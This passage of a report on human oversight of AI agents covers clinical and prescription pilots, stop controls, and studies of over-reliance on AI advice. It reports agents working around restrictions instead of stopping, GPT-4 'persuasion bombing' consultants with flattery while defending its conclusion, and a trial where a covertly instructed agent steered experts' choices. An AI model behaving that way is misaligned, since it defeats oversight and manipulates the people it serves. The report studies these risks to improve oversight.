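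AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians at this task. It covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. Its leading diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The raters also judged AMIE's reviewed cases to be of higher overall quality.

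It is less clear how much the reviewers contributed. They sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases, and thought that 45% of its messages might need a clinically significant edit. But their edits improved its diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits tended to make AMIE's proposed investigations worse and its follow-up recommendations better. The raters thought that 43% of the messages to patients had not received appropriate edits. By contrast, edits to the early-career physicians' drafts improved the diagnoses in a fifth of cases.

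Vedadi and colleagues point out that AMIE's better drafts left less room for improvement, so some of this contrast could be regression towards the mean. The reviewers also had no training in the task, couldn't contact the patient themselves, and made many edits for purposes the ratings may not have captured, such as adding safety warnings. Interviews and examples suggested the reviewers were good at correcting details AMIE had made up or got wrong. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. The note was internally consistent, so a reviewer could catch the mistake only by going back to the transcript.

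Even so, a hospital that tracked only how often its physicians changed a draft would have got too favourable a picture of these reviewers.

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% of the physician time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If each of the 7% of cases in which reviewers didn't approve a message needed a full consultation, the average would rise to about 67%. The comparison also draws on two different experiments. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were so long. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employs its authors.

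### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. This time AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched each chat live and had to interrupt if she saw an immediate danger to anyone, serious distress caused by the chat or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

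No chat met any of these conditions. The supervising physicians made remarks to patients in three cases, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. A hundred chats are too few to assess rare dangers well, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies and mental health complaints.

Patients then saw their own doctor, who had received a transcript and summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read either one before the appointment. This is limited evidence that a review can be skipped when it has to fit into an ordinary working day, though reading the transcript was only preparation and the doctor still examined the patient.

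AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Physicians who didn't know who had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors never saw AMIE's plans, so the study can't show whether a doctor's review would have improved them. Using AMIE also saved no physician time on the chats, because a physician watched each one from start to finish.

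Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger trial with the American provider Included Health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the trial as ongoing in August 2026.

### Which drafts to read closely

A professional with 30 drafts a day can't trace every claim in them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's particular weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases. These were design workshops, so they show what reviewers prefer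 but not which approach catches more errors.

The safest way to decide how closely to review an agent's work is by its stakes and reversibility, because a firm can judge these without relying on the agent. A pension transfer should always get a close review, while a routine letter usually needs only a glance. For something in between, such as a suggestion to move £2,000 between two funds, the level of review could depend on how sure the agent is.

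An agent's stated uncertainty is useful only if it is higher when the agent is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends confidence scores but warns that automated systems often can't assess their own limits. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue unless its designers have built in a way to hand over to a person. One of the EDPS's examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which British patients used through a National Health Service practice. It failed to detect some serious conditions, such as heart attacks.

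Suppose a firm's agents produce 1,000 drafts, of which 50 contain a serious error. The agents mark 200 drafts as uncertain, and these contain 30 of the errors. If advisers closely read only those 200 and catch all 30 errors, the other 20 still reach clients. If the firm also checked a random tenth of the 800 unmarked drafts, it would probably find about two of the 20. That is enough to show that unmarked drafts contain errors, but about 18 would still reach clients.

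### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing the effects of reviewing only a sample of cases instead of every one. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Utah's AI office can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can try a product under supervision. The chatbot covers about 190 common drugs. It can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

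The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, clinicians review renewals soon after the system issues them. In the third, they check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase differently, as a check of 10% of cases. If that is right, nine in ten renewals would already go unreviewed in the second phase.

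A physician who disagrees with a renewal in the first phase rejects it, but in the second phase she has to withdraw it, which means reaching the pharmacy or the patient before the patient takes the pills.

In May, Doctronic published results for its first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because second physicians saw only the cases that the first had declined to approve, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the approvals as well.

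The other 28% of requests went to a person, and physicians thought 31% of the clinical referrals were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that its agreements leave a company with nothing to gain by referring fewer cases. The incentive to refer fewer may be hard to remove, since patients who get their renewals quickly are more likely to come back.

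The physicians who supplied these figures work for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other, and that the risks in the disputed cases were generally mild. An earlier update, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

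The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for immediate suspension. The state refused a day later, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the phases in which that review would end. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

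The state has also tightened the condition for leaving the first phase. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 renewals. Now each group of drugs needs 250 renewals and the office's approval, so a good record on one group no longer counts towards another. But 250 renewals is a small sample for finding rare harms. If 1.2% of renewals contained a serious error, a group of 250 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

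Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even if she approved only the protocol the system follows. In the later phases, she would be responsible for prescriptions she had never seen. The state requires companies to insure against AI-related malpractice or cover the cost themselves, and forbids them from broadly disclaiming liability. These rules help injured patients more than they help the physician.

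In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Its term ran until October 2026, and the office can grant 12-month extensions, but they aren't automatic. In late October the office's published answers still gave the original end date, so it is unclear whether the pilot has continued.

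Utah has extended the approach to other kinds of care. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's system may write patients' first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. As a general rule, the state wants more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Acne creams and repeat prescriptions are sensible places to start by that rule, but success with them would be weak evidence about harder decisions.

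### What a real stop requires

Instructing an agent in its brief to stop when asked doesn't guarantee that it will. In 2026, agents sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A firm therefore needs to enforce the stop outside the model, for example by cancelling the agent's passwords or having the mail server refuse any letter without an adviser's approval. The stop should also apply to scheduled jobs and any other agents the first agent started.

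In Utah, outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses. The state replied that the pilot has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. Such a stop is strongest in the software that transmits the order, because that software can reject every controlled substance regardless of what a user gets the chatbot to request.

Stopping an agent also has to leave its work in a safe state. If an agent halts after selling a client's old investments but before buying the new ones, her money stays in cash while someone works out what happened. A firm can avoid this by having the agent prepare all the steps first and carry them out only as a complete set. In medicine, doing nothing can be dangerous, because a patient whose prescription renewal stops may run out of a drug she needs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the system in a second renewal pilot,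 run by Legion Health, to pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

A specific person must have the authority to stop the agent. In the Boston study, each chat had one trained physician who knew the four conditions for interrupting it and could do so without anyone's permission. Utah's AI office can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but the medical board can only advise the office. The 11 doctors who wanted to suspend Doctronic's pilot had relevant knowledge but lacked the authority to suspend it. A firm that lets several managers stop an agent should still name one who is on duty.

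Finally, people need to practise overriding and stopping agents. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated system could push the plane's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information about the system, and struggled to override it in emergencies. Two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A firm can run a test by stopping an agent halfway through a dummy case, timing how long it takes to halt, and checking what it has left unfinished. It should repeat the test whenever the model or its tools change, because a new connection to the firm's systems may bypass the existing stop control.

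### Why people don't override

A reviewer who has the right to override may rarely use it, partly because he fears being proved wrong. That fear may be rational. An adviser who accepts bad advice from the agent can put some of the blame on a tool that his firm chose, but he takes all the blame if he overrides good advice. Suppose a wrong override would bring him three times as much blame as a wrong acceptance. To protect himself, he should override only when he is more than 75% sure that the agent is wrong. If both mistakes would harm his client equally, she would benefit from an override whenever he is more than 50% sure.

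People may also feel unqualified to disagree with a system. The EDPS notes that operators may defer to a system's apparent expertise when it works with complex or specialised data. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the rating. This alone doesn't prove that they were reluctant to override it, since they may often have agreed with it. Experiments can better measure how often professionals accept wrong advice.

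Paperwork and speed targets make each other worse. Suppose the adviser has to finish eight files in an eight-hour day, and writing up an override takes 40 minutes. One override uses two-thirds of the hour meant for his next client. A doctor who stopped to read a patient's record would have looked slow on Cigna's monthly scorecards.

The reviewing physicians in the 2025 AMIE study told interviewers that the software gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. A reviewer who doubts a draft may well accept it if she needs one more fact before she can disagree and has no way to ask for it.

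Utah requires the companies in its pilots to treat a handover to a person as a sign that the system is working correctly. A firm could treat its advisers' overrides the same way by giving advisers time to write them up and excluding those files from the speed target.

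## Over-reliance and whether professionals catch errors

An adviser with the time and authority to override a bad draft may still send it because he hasn't noticed anything wrong. Several research teams have measured how often this happens by giving professionals faulty advice.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of bias

Over-reliance means accepting the agent's recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A reviewer relies on the agent appropriately to the extent that he avoids both.

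Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two can differ. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals analyse data with an AI agent. The designer who trusted agents least still let this one do the analysis because she didn't know how to do it herself. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." A data scientist who usually reads only his agents' summaries steered this one closely because the dataset was new to him. A firm that surveys its advisers' trust in an agent therefore won't learn how much they rely on it.

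Automation bias, or letting a machine's output replace one's own search, is one cause of over-reliance. An adviser shows it if he reads in the AI's draft that the client's old pension rises with prices and so doesn't check the scheme's rules. Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment towards it. An adviser can open every document and still be anchored. If the draft says the client's money will last until she is 94, he may settle on 92, when he would have said 87 without the draft.

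Researchers don't always separate automation bias from anchoring. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when they also saw the system's explanation first. One of the researchers calls this "a form of automation bias", though anchoring would explain it equally well.

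A reviewer can also over-rely without showing either bias. If the scheme's administrator has sent out the wrong rules, an adviser may carefully check the draft against them and still accept a mistake. Over-reliance means accepting a mistake, and the reviewer isn't always to blame for it.

### A thousand drafts

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong. He corrects 40 of the wrong ones but also overturns 27 of the 900 right ones.

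| | Accepts | Overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Draft is right | 873 | 27 | 900 |
| All drafts | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

His over-reliance is 60% (60 out of 100), and his under-reliance is 3% (27 out of 900). He accepts 93.3% of all drafts. Clients receive 87 wrong letters, 60 with errors he missed and 27 with errors he introduced.

A firm can easily collect the acceptance rate, because its software logs every click, but it can learn little from that rate alone. Two other reviewers might also overturn 67 drafts each, giving them the same acceptance rate of 93.3%. If one overturned only wrong drafts and corrected them all, 33 errors would remain, whereas if the other overturned only correct drafts, there would be 167.

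The acceptance rate also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. A perfect reviewer would accept 90% of these drafts, but 99% if only 1% contained mistakes.

A firm can measure over-reliance by planting errors, but the result depends on how obvious they are. *EduPanel* (2026) tested education experts on the output of three AI agents that grade teaching videos. The experts detected 29% of planted errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four. A firm that planted only obvious errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch subtler ones.

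When the recommendation is a number, researchers often calculate the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If the adviser first estimates that the client's money will last until she is 86, reads the agent's figure of 94 and settles on 92, the weight is 6/8, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted the agent's figure. The formula works only if he records his initial estimate before he sees the draft. It also can't be used when he and the agent start with the same number.

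Whether 0.75 is too much depends on who is usually more accurate. If the two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that gives the most accurate average is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{adviser}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{adviser}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{agent}}^2}$$

where each *σ* is the typical size of that party's error. If the adviser is typically off by four years and the agent by two, the best weight is 16/20, or 0.8, so he moved about the right distance. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and he moved too far.

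### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on radiologists reading breast X-rays. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

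| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Every mammogram they rated came with a suggestion, so the right-hand column includes some they would have misjudged anyway.

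A later study also tracked radiologists' eye movements. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at these images less often and for less time. This is close to the definition of automation bias, because the AI's suggestion replaced part of the radiologists' search.

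Errors from over-reliance can look much rarer when the system is usually right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists used an AI system to help diagnose lung tissue. By the strictest definition, adopting a wrong prediction made a pathologist's answer worse in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 observations, and the rate among those was 10%. This is still far below the mammography figures, although it excludes any wrong predictions that matched a mistake the pathologist would have made alone.

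### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

Learning about the weaknesses of language models might help professionals catch their errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial carried out in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both.

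Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. The other half saw them with deliberate errors in three of the six. Other physicians scored everyone's diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

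The average understates the effect of the errors, because only half the cases contained them. If those cases account for the whole difference, physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been even larger.

However, some of that difference probably reflects the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. A physician who caught all three errors and solved the cases unaided might still have scored lower than one who was given the right answers. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot were not enough to protect physicians from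 its errors.

The researchers' choice of errors also matters, because a mistake that no doctor could have recognised would be an unfair test. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when each recommendation came with a colour-coded accuracy rating. Physicians can therefore avoid at least some errors of this kind.

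### When the source seems to support a wrong answer

A reviewer who checks an agent's answer may still be misled by what he finds. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an agent called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

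With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Because they had all answered alone first, Chanda and colleagues could measure reliance more strictly than in the example of 1,000 drafts, by counting only the cases in which taking the advice could change whether the physician was right.

Physicians were initially right in 48 cases where CORA was wrong, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of them, an over-reliance rate of about 35%. They were initially wrong in 171 cases where CORA was right, and they did not adopt its answer in 61 of them, an under-reliance rate of about 36%. The looser measure would also count physicians as over-reliant if they had made the same mistake as CORA before seeing its answer.

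The citations strongly affected whether physicians followed CORA's advice. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one source seemed to support it. Apparent support also raised adoption of good advice from 34% to 77%.

These figures don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the sources themselves, and those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, although the instructions were to judge the two separately. The number of cases was also small. But the pattern matters for the pension adviser, who could follow a link to the scheme's rules, find a paragraph on yearly increases and approve a false claim because he missed that the paragraph covers only benefits earned after a certain date, and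 his client earned hers earlier.

Explanations from the system may not help professionals catch its errors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

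### Recruiters and lenders who knew about the bias

The physicians didn't know which recommendations were faulty. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues told some professionals in advance what was wrong with their system. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then decided how much of a loan to pay back. Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The recruiters earned more if an applicant they chose had completed more sums, and the lenders earned more if an applicant they chose had repaid more.

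About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that took both into account, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

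Whether the generic model's recommendations were errors depends on the standard. It predicted applicants' performance somewhat more accurately than the fair model (about 91% compared with 85%), and the professionals' pay depended on performance. A recruiter who cared mostly about her bonus had a reason to follow it. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and found that they saw their role as representing their employer, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment therefore tests the reviewer's motive at least as much as her attention. Planting errors in a diagnosis would not reveal a problem with the reviewer's motive, because doctors don't gain from a wrong diagnosis.

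### Arguing with the model

A reviewer who suspects a mistake may ask the agent about it. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Walsh, the management researcher Kate Kellogg describes what happened when consultants at the Boston Consulting Group tried this. They were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kellogg and her colleagues analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who had tried to validate GPT-4's output.

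GPT-4 mostly defended its original conclusion when a consultant challenged it. Its first replies added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant kept pushing, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions produced a wider mix of claims about credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

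*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, so the 72 are probably those who challenged the model. The logs show how GPT-4 argued, but not how many consultants it talked into a worse recommendation. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the researchers used a model from 2023 and that their task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of the "persuasion" was GPT-4 reasonably defending a choice that was also reasonable.

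Newer models may hold to their answers less rigidly, but changing them too easily, as the tool in Aon's pension test did, would be no better. An adviser checking whether an agent's projection should end at 85 would learn more from a table of life expectancies than from asking an agent that would keep 85 whatever the evidence, or switch to any age he suggested.

### Eleven circular models

Ma and colleagues watched professionals who had more to check than a single answer. The group included five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers, all at a large technology company. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm, using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took the task from a real hiring test, for which candidates had several days and no AI.

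As stated in the instructions, the data contained no record of who had left, so someone had to invent a substitute. When working alone, the agent typically built one from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label employees with long hours and few meetings as leavers, then train a model to predict leaving from hours and meetings. Such a model can reach 90% accuracy or more just by recovering the agent's own rule, but it provides no evidence about who will actually leave.

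Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of these models were circular, and none of the 11 people responsible noticed. One of them, a designer, had asked the agent whether the work met all the requirements, and another had several agents criticise each other's work. Both submitted complete notebooks that contained the flaw.

People who had said they trusted agents more were also more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better. A firm therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence in a draft as a sign that the draft is sound.

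The circular models produced no error message. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by having 36 people do programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that automatic checks caught, and sometimes had one that they missed. Participants readily identified the defects that the checks caught, but they often missed the others and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Not all the participants were professionals, but participants in the data-science study behaved similarly.

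In interviews before the experiment, one AI user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". Advisory agents' errors are seldom that obvious, and a pension projection that stops too early looks the same as a good one.

### What expertise protects against

Among the radiologists, the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. The difference was much smaller in Ma and colleagues' study, which grouped participants by how they rated their own data-science skills. Of those who trained a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices produced a circular one, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people.

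Expertise made more difference to whether people understood their own analysis. Experts averaged 51% on questions about it and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the three said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." He handed the work to several agents and ran out of time to review the result, so his expertise couldn't help him catch any mistakes in it.

The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the circularity were data scientists who had guided the agent in small steps. One of them understood everything about his analysis but completed only an eighth of the notebook. On average, participants with high understanding completed 30% of the task, compared with 76% for the others. A longer deadline might have reduced this trade-off between understanding and completion, but a professional with a queue of files faces a similar trade-off.

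Reading the agent's output carefully did not make up for a lack of expertise. Two designers read much of it closely, but both scored only 38% for the validity of their analysis. One said she couldn't really pick out problems but would keep reading. The experts who did better explored the data themselves and questioned the agent's assumptions.

Ma and colleagues also gave all 20 participants a written analysis to review without AI. More than half of them found most of the flaws that were plain from the text, such as a decision to leave out everyone who had not adopted the software under study. Almost nobody found flaws that required comparing a claim with the results. No participant noticed that one passage explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations were around −0.005, or practically zero.

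Expertise therefore seems to protect best against claims that sound wrong to someone who knows the field. A pension specialist would probably question a claim that transfers suit most people. But if a report says the client's money lasts to 95 and the chart beside it ends at 85, she might miss the discrepancy unless she routinely checks the text against the chart.

### When experts discount good advice

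Experts also make the mistake of relying too little on algorithms. Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on the topic have found "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it makes fewer mistakes. The aversion is strongest among physicians and other specialists with long training.

The Joint Research Centre experiment that showed professionals following a biased model also showed that they often disregarded the models' advice. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but the professionals earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair model partly to favour applicants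 who matched their own preferences, including a preference for their compatriots.

A well-known American trial may also show professionals failing to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have under-relied on GPT-4 by rejecting good answers. Others may have asked it the wrong questions and never seen good answers, which would not be under-reliance.

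A lack of influence in ordinary practice is similarly hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classification program could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence against direct copying, which is reassuring if the chatbot was wrong, but if it was right, the doctors may have ignored something useful.

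The same people can both over-rely and under-rely on advice, as the dermatologists did at almost equal rates. Telling them to trust CORA less might have preserved some of their right answers, but it would probably also have prevented some of the 110 corrections. They needed to get better at telling good advice from bad.

The balance between over-reliance and under-reliance matters most when the agent is usually right. In the example of 1,000 drafts, each percentage point of over-reliance leaves one more wrong letter, but each point of under-reliance adds nine, because there are nine times as many right drafts as wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer becomes more suspicious and corrects 60 of the wrong drafts instead of 40, but also overturns 90 of the right ones instead of 27. His over-reliance falls from 60% to 40%, but the number of wrong letters rises from 87 to 130.

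This count treats every wrong letter as equally harmful. But a pension transfer is normally irreversible, while a client whose adviser wrongly tells her to stay may be able to ask for another offer later. A firm could sensibly accept more under-reliance on recommendations to transfer than on recommendations to make routine changes between two similar funds.

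## How agents steer judgment calls

The circular models that Ma and colleagues found were wrong, whether or not anyone noticed. But the 65-year-old client's projection could reasonably end at age 90 or 95. Choosing between them is a judgment call, meaning that the evidence leaves more than one defensible option. Over-reliance means accepting an agent's mistake, so an adviser who accepts the agent's 90 hasn't over-relied, and the same would be true if the agent had proposed 95.

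The choice between two defensible options can determine whether the transfer looks affordable, and the client is paying for a professional's judgment about it. If the letter would have used 95 had the agent preferred 95, the adviser's review didn't affect that choice, even if he read every page. He may have had the power, knowledge, attention and motive to change a bad outcome, and left this one alone because nothing about it looked bad. Planted errors wouldn't reveal the problem, since he might catch all of them and still accept whichever defensible option the agent picked.

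Researchers can still measure this kind of influence if they vary which option the agent prefers. For a choice between options A and B,

$$\text{influence} = P(A \mid \text{agent favours } A) - P(A \mid \text{agent favours } B)$$

A result of 0 means the agent's preference makes no difference to the decision, and 1 means it always determines the decision. Calculating the result doesn't require knowing which option is better.

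### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial that measured influence in this way (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to examine the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

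Each participant analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it, and considered it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Participants worked for around an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They then submitted an estimate of the effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

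The task contained five judgment calls, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
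| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms improved with how much the others improved over the same period. Adjusting levels compares the two groups' productivity after allowing for known differences between them. Some choices also depend on what the cooperative values. It makes sense to weight farms by production if the cooperative cares most about the total harvest, and to count each farm equally if it cares about its typical member.

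For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. According to Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the agent was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

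### How much the coin decided

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so someone who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time. A more informative measure of influence is how much more often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it (86%) than when it favoured the alternative (14%), a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these choices. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's preference.

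Participants who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed with them switched 60% of the time, according to Cornelißen. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect of the agent's preference on switching at 53 points. But participants seldom had to give up a view they had expressed. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the choices, and the researchers suspect that many participants hadn't yet formed their own. In 39% of the choices, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

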